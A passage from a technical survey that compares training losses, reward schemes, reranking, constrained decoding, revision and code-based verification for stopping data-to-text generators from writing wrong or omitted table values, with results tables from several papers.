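| Basic Transformer | 49.89 |
| With copying | 54.29 |
| With copying and a more compact word-vector table | 54.36 |
| The same, with *L*<sub>disagree</sub> | 55.30 |
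| The same, with *L*<sub>OT</sub> on all words | 55.46 |
| The same, with *L*<sub>OT</sub> on nouns | 55.80 |
| The same, with *L*<sub>disagree</sub> and *L*<sub>OT</sub> on nouns | 56.10 |

Copying raised the score by 4.4 points, and the two losses together added 1.7. Human raters also preferred the full model. In its texts, 79.8% of the entities were in the table, compared with 76.6% for the best earlier system, though that system also had a different architecture.

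The definition of *L*<sub>OT</sub> suggests that it hardly constrains digits. Standard tools for finding nouns label "2" as a number, so only "miles" would enter the calculation, and "2 miles" and "5 miles" would have the same loss. One output in the paper is consistent with this. The record lists the physicist William Ayrton as a Fellow of the Royal Society but gives no year. Despite being trained with the new losses, the model added that he was elected in 1901. Two comparison systems generated 1889 and 1902, so at least two of the three years are wrong.

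The ablation doesn't support this suspicion, however. If leaving out the digits did much damage, matching all the words should have worked better than matching only nouns, but its PARENT-T score was slightly lower (55.46 against 55.80). PARENT-T is a poor test of this, though, because one wrong digit has little effect on the score of a text several sentences long. Matching all the words might also do little to prevent wrong numbers. For example, if the vectors for "2" and "5" have a cosine of 0.8 and the number carries a tenth of the total weight, writing the wrong one adds only 0.02 to the loss.

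So these two losses do almost nothing to make the model get digits right, though copying and the log loss still help somewhat. In the Ayrton example, all five systems reproduced his dates of birth and death correctly. Numbers that are in the record seem easier to get right, but the paper doesn't count wrong numbers separately.

### Heavier weights and named mistakes

A more direct approach is to multiply the log loss of each token by a weight *a*ₜ that is higher for values:

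$$L_a=-\sum_{t}a_t\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},B)$$

In the earlier 12-token example, the model gave the distance, "2", a probability of 0.45 and every other token 0.95, so "2" accounted for 59% of the loss. Multiplying the loss on "2" by 10 raises its share to 93%. Swapping the probabilities of "2" and "5" then raises the loss by 1.2 instead of 0.12.

Giving values extra weight in training can help a model that hasn't yet learned to read the table. But it can't correct mistakes in the reference texts, and it also gives extra weight to the wrong values they contain.

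Weighting also doesn't make the loss depend on which wrong values get the remaining probability. Unlikelihood training fills this gap by adding a penalty for a particular wrong token *v*:

$$L_{\text{wrong}}=-\log\big(1-P(v\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},B)\big)$$

If the wrong value *v* is "5" and the model gives the correct value "2" a probability of 0.45, the penalty is 0.80 when all the remaining probability is on "5" and 0.01 when it is spread evenly over fifty values. The loss therefore targets this specific mistake, but only if someone has chosen "5" as the wrong value. For a table, the obvious choices are values of the same slot in other rows, since the model is likely to confuse them with the correct one. Any other row with the same distance would have to be left out, or the loss would penalize the correct answer.

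### Losses that use numeric distance

The log loss also ignores how far a wrong number is from the right one. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don't Guess*, proposed a number token loss (NTL) that takes this into account. Its better version multiplies the probability of each number token by that number's distance from the correct one:

$$L_{\text{NTL}}=\sum_{j}p_j\,|y-v_j|$$

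Here *y* is the correct number, *v*ⱼ is the number that token *j* stands for, and *p*ⱼ is its probability. Training adds 0.3 times the NTL to the log loss. If the correct distance is 2 miles and the model puts 0.45 on "2" and 0.55 on "5", the NTL is 0.55 × 3 = 1.65. If the 0.55 is on "3" instead, the NTL is 0.55 × 1 = 0.55. The loss therefore penalizes "5 miles" more than "3 miles".

The other version squares the difference between the correct number and the average predicted number. This can give wrong predictions a low loss, because errors above and below the correct number cancel out. If the correct number is 2, a model that puts half its probability on "1" and half on "3" has a loss of 0, although it would never write "2". Zausinger and colleagues rely on the log loss to correct such cases and prefer the first version.

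NTL raised the accuracy of the language model T5 from 64% to 75% on a large set of mathematics questions. It did not change the text scores on a reading task where numbers made up only 1.5% of the answer tokens. Neither test involved describing records. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the economic behaviour of households, found that NTL also improved fine-tuned models' predictions of amounts and probabilities, where a nearly correct value is still useful.

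A close answer is also useful for the distance to a gas station, since a driver who hears "3 miles" instead of "2 miles" will hardly mind. Digit-by-digit losses handle addresses strangely. Suppose the correct address is 200 Alester Ave. Writing 209 changes the last digit by 9, while writing 300 changes the first digit by 1. NTL would penalize 209, which is probably a few doors away, nine times as much as 300, which may be on the next block. It would add no penalty for "200 Ames Ct", because the number is right and only the street is wrong.

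Zausinger and colleagues acknowledge that NTL treats all digit positions alike. A later loss called NTIL, as *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) describes it, gives more weight to leading digits and adds terms for the number as a whole. One of these is the relative error

$$L_{\text{rel}}=\frac{|X-Y|}{\max(X,Y)+\epsilon}$$

where *X* and *Y* are the predicted and correct numbers and ε is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. This gives 0.04 for 209 and 0.33 for 300, which is a sensible order for house numbers. It still makes no sense for a phone number or a postcode, where a number that is off by one is simply wrong.

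In *DEL*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection, noting that digits often serve as symbols, as in dates, addresses and serial numbers. When they plotted a language model's internal vectors for the ten digits, the digits were not in numerical order, and 0 was close to 8. Their own loss penalises wrong digits without regard to distance. On seven sets of mathematics problems, it raised a small model's average accuracy from 52.9% to 55.1%. Adding NTL's distance term lowered the result to 54.3%, though NTL on its own, at 53.8%, still beat the ordinary log loss. These differences are small, but if numeric distance isn't clearly helpful even in mathematics, there is less reason to expect it to help with copying an address.

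Another method, DIST², seems particularly unsuitable for records. It trains the model towards a softened target that gives some probability to numbers near the right one:

$$q_j=\frac{e^{-|y-v_j|/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{-|y-v_i|/\tau}}$$

With τ = 1 and a correct digit of 2, the target is 0.48 for "2" and 0.18 each for "1" and "3". The objective still includes the ordinary log loss, which favours certainty, but Zheng and colleagues found that models trained this way were much less certain about digits than before. That uncertainty is unwarranted when the record gives the exact value, such as 2 miles.

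A loss could penalise errors in each slot according to the slot's meaning. NTL can take its penalties for confusing two numbers from any table, and Zausinger and colleagues describe a setting that flattens them until every wrong digit gets the same penalty. Since the record shows which slot each value belongs to, a developer could use penalties that grow with the numerical error for distances and flat penalties for addresses and phone numbers. These penalties would be more sensible, but they still wouldn't tie a value to its row. The loss would penalise a wrong "5 miles" for being 3 miles off, not for being the hospital's distance.

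### Rewarding facts that are in the record

Most of the losses so far score a model while it reads a correct text. With reinforcement learning, the model writes a text of its own, a program gives the words a reward, and training makes well-rewarded words more likely. Nie, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Consistency Verification into Neural Data-to-Document Generation*, used this method for basketball reports. They adapted Wiseman and colleagues' way of extracting facts. For each word *t* in the generated text, the fidelity reward is

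$$R^F_t=\beta\sum_{i}\mathbb 1[t\in r_i]\,\big(\mathbb 1[r_i\in x]-b\big)$$

The sum runs over the extracted facts *r*ᵢ. The first indicator is 1 if the word is part of the fact's entity or value, and the second is 1 if the fact is in the data *x*. Nie and colleagues set β to 1.5 and *b* to 2/3, so a word's reward rises by 0.5 for a fact that is in the data and falls by 1 for a fact that isn't.

Suppose the model writes "Valero is 5 miles away" and the program extracts (Valero, distance, 5 miles). If the table doesn't contain that whole fact, both "Valero" and "5" lose a point, even if "5 miles" appears elsewhere in the table. Of the methods described so far, this one best fits the problem of wrong-row values.

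A second reward, for content, checks whether the facts are also in the reference. The table shows the results on the test games with two extraction programs, a good one with 94.7% precision on the references and a poor one with 46.0%.

| Training | Extraction program | Facts in data (%) | Correct facts per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss only | None | 75.4 | 22.2 |
| Fidelity reward | Good | 77.6 | 22.6 |
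| Content reward | Good | 76.2 | 19.5 |
| Both rewards | Good | 81.1 | 22.2 |
| Fidelity reward | Poor | 73.6 | 16.3 |
| Content reward | Poor | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Both rewards | Poor | 77.8 | 22.7 |

With both rewards and the good program, the share of accurate facts rose by nearly 6 points, and the texts contained as many correct facts as before. But the evaluation used the same kind of extraction program as the reward, so part of the gain could come from the model learning to phrase facts in ways the program recognises. The paper has no human evaluation to rule this out. Thomson and Reiter later found that an extended version of this metric missed about two thirds of wrong numbers, and a reward can't penalise errors that its extraction program misses.

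### Saying less

A model can also raise its accuracy by stating fewer facts. "Valero is a gas station" contains no wrong distance, so a metric that only counts errors will give it a perfect score. The fidelity reward also creates this incentive. If a fact has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward for stating it is 0.5*p* − (1 − *p*) per word, which is positive only if *p* is above 2/3. Below that, the model does better by leaving the fact out, for a reward of zero. A developer may want this for an address, since leaving it out is better than giving the hospital's address instead. But the reply is then useless to a driver who asked only for the address.

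A poor extraction program can make the reward harmful. If the program recognises a correct fact only 46% of the time, even a true statement loses about 0.3 points on average, so the model should learn to state fewer facts. With the fidelity reward alone, the number of correct facts fell from 22.2 to 16.3, and accuracy fell slightly. But that penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained with both rewards and the same program did not lose correct facts and became more accurate. Nie and colleagues attribute the damage to noise in the extracted facts.

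A system can have a low error count because it leaves out data, even if it wasn't trained with a reward. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* describes a method that keeps the ordinary log loss but changes the training texts. A large model writes descriptions of records, and a small model learns from them. This gave fewer errors than prompting the small model or fine-tuning it on WebNLG. The researchers also checked how much of the data the texts covered and found that the small models weren't just writing less. By contrast, a large model that they had first fine-tuned on the E2E restaurant data had competitive error counts in some of the simpler domains but covered much less of the input, possibly because E2E references often leave out slots.

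The usual remedy is to reward coverage too. PARENT-T does this by including the share of the table that the text expresses, and the content reward does it in part by favouring facts from the reference. But a model rewarded for mentioning every slot may add details the user didn't ask for.

### Preference training on pairs of texts

Large language models often go through preference training, in which they learn from pairs of texts, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate reward program. For an input *x*, a preferred text *y*⁺ and a rejected text *y*⁻, its loss is

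$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed copy from before this training, and β controls how far the model may move from that copy. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

A loss that compares a correct text with an incorrect one suits wrong values well if the two texts differ only in the value, as when "Valero is a gas station at 200 Alester Ave, 2 miles away" is paired with the same sentence saying "5 miles". The tokens before the number, and their contexts, are identical in both texts, so their contributions cancel. The loss then depends almost entirely on the choice between "2" and "5", whereas in the log loss the number is one token among twelve.

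The DPO loss depends only on how the probability of the correct text changes relative to that of the wrong one. If the correct sentence becomes half as probable and the wrong one a hundred times less probable, the loss still improves, from 0.69 to 0.52 with β = 0.1. The lost probability could go to another wrong value, such as "4 miles". It therefore makes sense to combine DPO with some training on the correct text alone.

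Duong and colleagues have already used preference training for data-to-text generation. Their rejected examples were their SCOPE texts, in which a model that couldn't see the record chose some of the tokens. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, show in more detail how the choice of rejected texts matters, though for document summaries. They had a language model replace names and other entities in correct summaries with false ones, and then rewrote some sentences to include unsupported information. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, and the table gives the models' faithfulness scores (higher is better).

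| Parameters | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO helped the small models, but at 3 billion parameters and above it was no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The larger models were already close to the maximum on this score, so a finer measure might still show a difference. The small models don't seem to have improved by leaving information out. A language model judge rated the completeness of the 0.5-billion model's summaries at 2.57 before training and 2.66 after DPO, and the 1.5-billion model's rating hardly changed.

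The smallest model's score depended a good deal on the kind of error in the rejected texts. It scored 0.71, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning, when the only errors were swapped entities. Also rewriting one sentence raised the score to 0.77, but rewriting half or more of the summary brought it back to 0.71. Lakara and colleagues suspect that when the rejected text differs too much from the preferred one, the model learns to imitate the preferred text's style instead of its accuracy.

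That explains why heavy rewriting failed, but not the result for swapped entities, which change the style least and are the closest equivalent of writing "5 miles" for "2 miles". The false names, which a language model chose, may have been too easy to tell from the real ones. A value from another row of the same table would be a harder and more useful contrast. The swaps may also have reduced wrong names without noticeably changing the faithfulness score for whole summaries.

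## Choosing, constraining and repairing the model's output

A developer who can't retrain a generator, or who still sees errors after retraining it, can work on its output. The generator can write several texts, and a second program can pick one. A program can also constrain the generator as it writes, or correct the finished text.

### Picking the best candidate

Candidate texts usually come from beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. Normally the system outputs the most probable finished text. A reranker changes the order by checking each candidate against the record.

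In *Sequence-to-Sequence Generation for Spoken Dialogue via Deep Syntax Trees and Strings*, Dušek and Jurčíček (2016) built TGen's reranker around a classifier. The classifier predicts, as a list of ones and zeros, whether a text expresses each combination of slot and value found in the training data. A second list shows which of those combinations the record contains. The penalty depends on the number of positions where the two lists differ (the Hamming distance).

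If a candidate gives the distance to Valero as 5 miles, the lists differ in two positions, because "distance = 2 miles" is missing and "distance = 5 miles" is extra. A candidate that leaves out the distance differs in only one. Each difference subtracts 100 from the candidate's log probability. The 12-token Valero sentence in the earlier example had a log probability of about −1.4, so the candidate with the fewest detected errors will nearly always rank first.

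The researchers tested TGen on 202 restaurant records and counted errors in 42 outputs. Always taking the most probable token gave 37 errors, and beam search with 100 candidates gave 32. Reranking those candidates reduced the errors to 19. Most of the errors without reranking were confusions between similar values. For a French restaurant by the river, for example, both methods without reranking produced "italian food", while the reranked output had the correct cuisine.

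This is good evidence that a reranker can catch wrong values, but only values that occur in its training data, because an address it was never trained on has no position in the list. Dušek and Jurčíček replaced names and phone numbers with placeholders. If addresses are replaced too, the classifier can't distinguish Valero's from the hospital's.

### A classifier trained on damaged texts

DataTuner, the system in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (Harkous, Groves and Saffari, 2020), generates five candidate texts with a fine-tuned GPT-2 and reranks them with a classifier. The classifier takes the record and the text together as input, so it can compare values that were not in its training data. It labels each candidate as accurate or as having one of four kinds of error. DataTuner ranks the accurate candidates first and uses GPT-2's own scores to break ties.

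To train the classifier, the researchers damaged correct texts automatically:

- For an omission, they deleted the shortest sentence.
- For a repetition, they inserted a copy of a sentence.
- For a hallucination, they inserted a sentence from another text.
- For a value error, they replaced a value with a different one from the same record.

The last method works poorly on a record with a single row. The Valero row contains only one distance, so the replacement for "2 miles" must be a name, a type or an address. A sentence ending in "gas station away" is easy to reject without checking any numbers. If the record is the whole table, only seven of the other 39 cells are distances, so a random replacement usually has the same problem. Values of the same slot from other rows would work better, as in preference training.

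LDC2017T10 contains graphs of sentence meanings, and ViGGO contains replies about video games. For each dataset, crowd workers compared 150 outputs with human-written texts and rated fluency from 1 to 7.

| Data | Accurate, no reranking (%) | Accurate, reranked (%) | Fluency, no reranking | Fluency, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 80.0 | 84.0 | 5.20 | 5.23 |
| LDC2017T10 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 4.87 | 4.79 |
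| Cleaned E2E | 90.7 | 92.0 | 5.46 | 5.46 |
| ViGGO | 82.7 | 86.0 | 5.76 | 5.77 |

Accuracy rose on all four datasets, by at most six texts out of 150, and fluency hardly changed. The classifier's F1 was 97% to 98% on texts with artificial errors, but it agreed with expert labels on only 88% to 93% of real outputs. The expert sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the gap is probably smaller in normal use.

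### Reading coverage from attention

Juraska and Walker (2021), in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, avoided training a classifier at all. Their method, SEA-GUIDE, uses the attention weights that T5 and BART assign to the record as they write. It relies on three patterns:

1. Just after the model copies a value word for word, its lowest layer puts a very high weight on that value. SEA-GUIDE marks the slot as expressed.
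2. Just before the model paraphrases a value, the lower half of its layers tend to focus on it. SEA-GUIDE marks the slot provisionally.
3. When the model is about to end the text, it often gives some weight to slots it has left out. SEA-GUIDE then removes their provisional marks.

The system chooses the candidate with the fewest detected errors. If the model generated "Valero is a gas station at 200 Alester Ave", its attention to "2 miles" in the input at the end of the sentence would reveal that it had omitted the distance.

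The next table compares slot error rates (SER) after reranking by an automatic method with those after reranking by hand-written rules. The automatic method is TGen's classifier in the first row and SEA-GUIDE in the others. The two studies define SER slightly differently, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Generator and data | No reranking | Automatic reranker | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
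| TGen, original E2E | 15.94 | 4.27 | 1.80 |
| T5-small, E2E | 2.85 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| T5-small, ViGGO | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| T5-small, MultiWOZ | 1.06 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

SEA-GUIDE came close to the hand-written rules on the restaurant data and removed about half of the errors on the other two datasets. The rules had an advantage because they were also used to calculate the SER. On E2E, beam search without reranking did worse than taking the most probable token each time, which gave an SER of 1.60%. Juraska and Walker attribute this to noise in the training texts. The most probable text overall can leave out a slot.

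SEA-GUIDE is less suited to catching wrong values, because it tracks which part of the record the model attends to and doesn't compare the words in the text with those in the record. A model could attend to "2 miles" and still write "5 miles". In one example, the record listed a game as available on Linux, but SEA-GUIDE found no error in a text that described it as unavailable there. Such mistakes with yes-or-no slots were its most common failure. It also can't detect invented content that has no connection to the record.

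Wrong-row values might be easier to catch. If the model copies the hospital's address instead of Valero's, its attention should be on the hospital's cell, and Valero's address would remain unmarked. But Juraska and Walker didn't test tables with several similar rows. The method also needs access to the model's internal weights, which companies that offer large language models online don't usually provide.

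### When every candidate has the same error

A reranker can only choose from what the generator has written, so even a perfect one will pick a wrong text if every candidate is wrong. The candidates come from the same model and the same table, so they may share a mistake. If the model confuses the two rows, all five candidates may be versions of the same error, such as "Valero is 5 miles away" and "Valero is 5 miles from here". Suppose a generator gets Valero's distance wrong in one text out of ten. If the errors were independent, all five candidates would be wrong for only one record in 100,000, but shared mistakes can make this more common.

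When Dušek and colleagues reranked TGen's candidates with the same script that calculated the slot error rate (SER), an error could remain only if the script found no error-free candidate. The SER was 1.80% with the script and 4.27% with the learned classifier, so more than half of the errors left by the classifier came from choosing the wrong candidate and the rest from having no error-free candidate to choose. After TGen was trained on cleaned data, reranking with the script left an SER of only 0.03%.

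DataTuner's classifier rejected 18.6% of the WebNLG outputs before reranking and 8.3% afterwards. In those 8.3% of cases, it classified none of the five candidates as accurate. A system could at least withhold these texts.

Sampling tokens at random gives more varied candidates than beam search. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, sampled eight answers to each question about a table and kept those with the fewest misread or omitted values. On 1,509 questions where some of the language model Qwen3-8B's answers contained such an error and others didn't, this raised average accuracy from 64.6% to 70.4%. Taking the most common answer instead did about as well, at 70.8%, and combining the two methods gave 73.5%.

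These gains are probably close to the best possible. The model that looked for errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was given the correct answers. Questions were also excluded if all eight answers misread the table, in which case no selection method can guarantee a correct answer.

### Steering each token

Instead of waiting for finished candidates, a program can influence each token. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, trained a classifier, which they call a critic, to judge whether an unfinished text still matches its record *B*. The score of the next token is

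$$\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},B)+\lambda\log P(\text{match}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t,B)$$

where λ sets the critic's influence. On WebNLG, λ was 0.25.

Suppose that after "Valero is located at" the generator gives "899" a probability of 0.50 and "200" a probability of 0.40, while the critic gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The combined scores correspond to 0.50 × 0.1<sup>0.25</sup> = 0.28 for "899" and 0.40 × 0.9<sup>0.25</sup> = 0.39 for "200", so the correct number is chosen. With this λ, a ninefold difference between the critic's scores can outweigh only a 1.7-fold difference between the generator's probabilities, so "899" would still have been chosen if the generator had made it twice as probable as "200". The critic therefore helps most when the generator's probabilities are close.

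The method considers only the generator's five most probable tokens, so it can't recover a value outside them. It also phases in the critic over the first five tokens, because the critic is unreliable on very short texts. The critic therefore has little influence on a name at the start of a sentence.

Five experts examined 100 WebNLG outputs from each version. With the simplest critic, trained on texts whose last word had been replaced at random, the share of outputs with unsupported facts fell from 40% to 30%, the share with omissions from 25% to 20%, and the share with fluency problems from 20% to 17%.

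Critics trained on the generator's own likely continuations reduced unsupported facts only to 37%, although they should have been better at spotting its mistakes. The paper's examples suggest why. For a ship 125.8 metres long, one training text labelled as wrong begins "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m", which is true and differs from the reference only because the reference mentions the engine first. Training on such examples teaches a critic to reject some correct values.

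### Requiring a value to appear

A stricter approach is to forbid any output that breaks a rule, such as one requiring a reply to contain both "Valero" and "2 miles". This rule ensures that the distance appears, but not that the reply uses it correctly. "Valero is 2 miles from the hospital" passes, even though the 2 miles is Valero's distance from the driver. A reply that swaps the distances of Valero and the hospital also passes.

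Balakrishnan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, constrained the structure of the reply as well. Their input is a tree that groups the slots belonging to each statement. Valero's name and distance would form one group, and the hospital's name and distance another. The generator learns to write labelled brackets around the corresponding words:

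`[INFORM [name Valero] is [distance 2 miles] away]`

During beam search, a program blocks an opening bracket if its label doesn't belong in the current group or has already been used there. It blocks a closing bracket until everything in the group has been expressed, except details that the tree repeats. This prevents most omissions and keeps the slots of different places in separate groups.

However, the program checks the labels but not the words inside the brackets, so `[distance 5 miles]` in Valero's group would pass even if the data gave a different distance. Balakrishnan and colleagues found some outputs with a wrong value under a correct label, and others with an invented value and no brackets. It would help to have the generator write a placeholder inside the brackets, which a program could then replace with the value from the same group.

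Human judges rated the outputs as correct or incorrect and as grammatical or ungrammatical. The table shows the percentages that passed.

| Method | Weather, correct | Restaurants, correct | Weather, grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list of slots | 77.1 | 63.9 | 98.8 |
| Tree, no constraints | 87.6 | 83.9 | 95.3 |
| Tree with constraints | 91.8 | 85.9 | 95.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the tree, and the constraints added two to four points. The figures leave out inputs for which the constrained system found no valid output, about 1.5% of the weather test. In most of those cases it got stuck and produced text such as "will be be be". Such obvious failures are safer than a wrong address, but a voice assistant would need a fallback for them.

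Unlike the other methods here, this one requires a generator trained on texts with labelled brackets. For the weather data, annotators labelled the brackets by hand. For the restaurant data, the researchers added them automatically, with some mistakes.

### Rewriting a draft

Li, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Slot-consistent NLG for Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Iterative Rectification Network*, trained a second model to correct drafts written with placeholders. At each step, the model either copies a word from the draft or writes a new one. It repeats the process until the draft has the same slots as the record or the number of repetitions reaches a limit.

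The correcting model is trained on the generator's own mistakes, on drafts it failed to fix in the previous round, and on records paired with reference texts for slightly different records. The researchers added these mismatched pairs because real mistakes are scarce and tend to involve the same few slots.

Part of the training uses reinforcement learning. If *g*(*x*) is the set of slots in the record and *g*(*y*) the set in the corrected draft, the reward for slots is

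$$r=-\lvert g(y)\,\triangle\, g(x)\rvert$$

where △ selects the slots that are in only one of the two sets. (The paper prints a minus sign in place of △, which, read strictly as set subtraction, would ignore omissions.) For the Valero record, "[name] is a [type], [distance] away" gets −1 because the address is missing. Two further rewards encourage fluent wording and similarity to the reference.

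In one example, the record gives a television's name, family, audio and size. The draft leaves out the audio and adds a price. The first revision removes the price, the second changes only the wording, and the third adds the audio.

| System | Restaurants | Hotels | Laptops | Televisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGen | 0.84 | 4.14 | 0.87 | 2.32 |
| SC-LSTM | 0.38 | 3.07 | 0.79 | 2.31 |
| RALSTM (best earlier system) | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
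| Retrieved draft, corrected | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

These error rates count missing and redundant placeholders, not wrong values in finished sentences. The method in the last row starts from an existing template with similar slots instead of a neural draft. Correcting TGen's drafts also reduced its error rate for televisions by 1.99 points, to 0.33%. Human raters found the corrected texts more informative (4.72 out of 5, up from 4.49) and slightly more natural. On the laptop data, removing the slot reward raised the error rate from 0.29% to 0.75%, and removing the artificial mistakes raised it to 0.83%.

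A program fills the placeholders, so wrong values within a single record are unlikely. But if an earlier step fetched the hospital's row by mistake, the draft would still have the right slots, and the model would have nothing to correct.

### Revision by a large language model

A large language model can revise a finished text without placeholders. In *XQDT*, Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026) trained a checker to mark each fact in a record as correct, incorrect or omitted in the text, and to list facts in the text that aren't in the record. A second model uses this output to revise the text, for up to three rounds. If a text places Valero at 899 Ames Ct, the checker should mark the record's fact (Valero, address, 200 Alester Ave) as incorrect. Since the fact includes the place's name, the mark doesn't depend on whether the wrong address appears elsewhere in the table.

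The checker's training examples of incorrect facts resemble this problem more closely than DataTuner's do. The researchers left the text unchanged and altered the record, often by substituting a related value. The text therefore stays fluent, and the checker has to compare it with the record to find the error.

The next table shows scores on WebNLG after three rounds with two fairly small language models. In self-revision, the model has to find the errors itself. The last column gives PARENT, which compares a text with both the reference and the data.

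| Revising model | Method | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original text | 53.81 | 65.60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Self-revision | 51.54 | 65.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Marked errors | 53.69 | 65.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-revision | 47.26 | 62.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Marked errors | 53.88 | 65.71 |

Marking errors kept the models from damaging the text, but hardly improved it. The original generator was already strong on WebNLG, which left little to correct. The revisions may also have corrected more wrong values than BLEU and PARENT can measure, but the researchers didn't have people count errors in the revised texts.

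The checker also raises false alarms. On machine-written texts with natural errors, about 31% of the errors it reported were not errors, and it missed about 26% of the real ones. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues note that false alarms can cause unnecessary edits. A reviser told that Valero's correct address is wrong might replace it with another address from the table.

Self-revision also has a more basic problem. Yang and colleagues found that once a model had misread a table, it often repeated the error because it relied on its own earlier text more than on the table. Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit, misquote or invent table content reduced the share of answers with such errors only from 14.0% to 12.5%.

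They had more success discarding a faulty passage and generating it again until a separate model accepted it. This raised final-answer accuracy by up to 12 points, again with a checker that had access to the correct answers. The rejected error isn't in the model's input when it tries again, though the model can still repeat it.

### Costs and kinds of error

The evidence is strongest for omissions, which most of these experiments measured directly. None of them tested whether a generator can describe one row in a table of many similar rows, so the column below on wrong-row values is inferred from how each method works.

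| Method | Extra work | Fluency | Wrong values | Wrong-row values | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGen's reranker | Several candidates and a classifier | No loss found | If seen in training | Not with placeholders | Yes |
| DataTuner | Five candidates and a large classifier | Unchanged | Yes | With suitable training | Yes |
| SEA-GUIDE | Ten candidates | No loss found | Unreliable | Possibly | Yes |
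| Critic-driven decoding | A classifier at every token | Slightly better | If the generator is unsure | If the generator is unsure | Some |
| Constrained decoding | Bracketed training texts | Mixed | Only wrong labels | Only wrong grouping | Yes |
| Rectification network | Second model, repeated rewriting | Slightly better | Placeholders prevent most | No | Yes |
| Revision from marked errors | Checker and reviser, up to three rounds | About the same | Yes | Yes, if the checker notices | Yes |

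Reranking takes fairly little compute because the classifier reads each finished candidate once. A 12-token sentence with five candidates needs five checks, while critic-driven decoding needs up to 60. Harkous and colleagues also tried reranking at every step and found that it barely improved accuracy. SEA-GUIDE needs no classifier, and on a graphics processor it took 11% to 18% longer than reranking with hand-written rules. Revision by a large language model is probably the slowest method because each round requires a check and a complete new text. The delay matters less for a written report than for a driver waiting for an address.

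## Letting code supply and verify the values

A program that looks up an address in the source table always returns the stored value, whereas a classifier that checks the address can be wrong. Several recent systems therefore return part of the work to ordinary code and use a large language model for the wording. The code may insert the values, check them, calculate them or test conclusions drawn from them.

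### Pointing to a field instead of writing its value

In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced SymGen. The prompt contains the data as JSON and tells the model to name a field in double braces wherever it would write a value:

`{{valero.name}} is {{valero.distance}} away, at {{valero.address}}.`

A parser then replaces each pointer with the stored value. This is delexicalisation with placeholders that name both the row and the slot. Eric and colleagues' network used such placeholders too, but a general language model can write them without special training. The interface can also show which cell a value came from when the reader hovers over the value.

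Three of the researchers checked the pointers in summaries of 20 basketball games from RotoWire. GPT-3.5 chose the right field 99.8% of the time and GPT-4 99.5%. A simple program that searched finished text for stored values and linked them to fields was right only 35% to 46% of the time, presumably because many cells hold the same number. In some conditions, up to 4% of texts contained a pointer that the parser couldn't resolve and printed as "undefined".

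The researchers then recruited 60 people to compare basketball summaries with their tables. Each person judged four summaries, two of them with links to the data. The researchers had put an error in about half of the summaries by replacing one pointer with another whose value differed by at most 2.

The links reduced the average checking time from 2.50 to 1.98 minutes, about 20%, and raised people's confidence from 4.44 to 4.63 out of 5, but people were no better at finding the errors. This is a little surprising, because the links revealed the errors. In one practice example, Stephen Curry's "38 points" linked to his team's three-point percentage. The study was small enough that it could have missed a modest benefit.

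SymGen also can't guarantee that the words around a value match it. As with other placeholders, a pointer to the hospital's address can follow "Valero is located at". The model can also write a value without a pointer, or draw a wrong conclusion from correct values. In one answer about company finances, GPT-3.5 pointed to the right numbers and then picked the wrong one as the highest.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

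Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a method developed at the World Bank in which the model writes the number and code decides whether to mark it as verified:

1. A program fetches the data and makes a claim record for each value. The record has an identifier, an indicator, an entity, a time, the value, its unit and other details such as the dataset version.
2. The model writes each number inside a tag with the record's identifier. This is a claim-bound token, such as `<claim id="clm_7ef6">5.7</claim>`.
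3. The program that displays the reply, called the renderer, looks up the identifier and compares the two numbers.
4. If they match, the renderer adds a check mark. If they don't, it adds a warning. A number without a tag gets no mark.

Solatorio's example is a record of the Philippines' economic growth in 2024, which was 5.7%. A policy specifies which of four matching rules apply:

| Rule | When a number matches the stored value | Example |
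|---|---|---|
| Exact | The two are equal | "5.7" for 5.7 |
| Rounding | Both round to the same number at a set precision | "6" for 5.7, with whole numbers |
| Alias | The two are equal after an approved change of scale | "3 thousand" for 3,000 |
| Tolerance | The difference is within a set limit and the text has a word such as "about" | "about 5.8" for 5.7 |

"6%" fails the exact rule and passes if the policy allows rounding to whole numbers. But Solatorio's rounding rule rounds both numbers before comparing them, so "6.4%" would also pass. It would be safer to round only the stored value and require the text to match it exactly.

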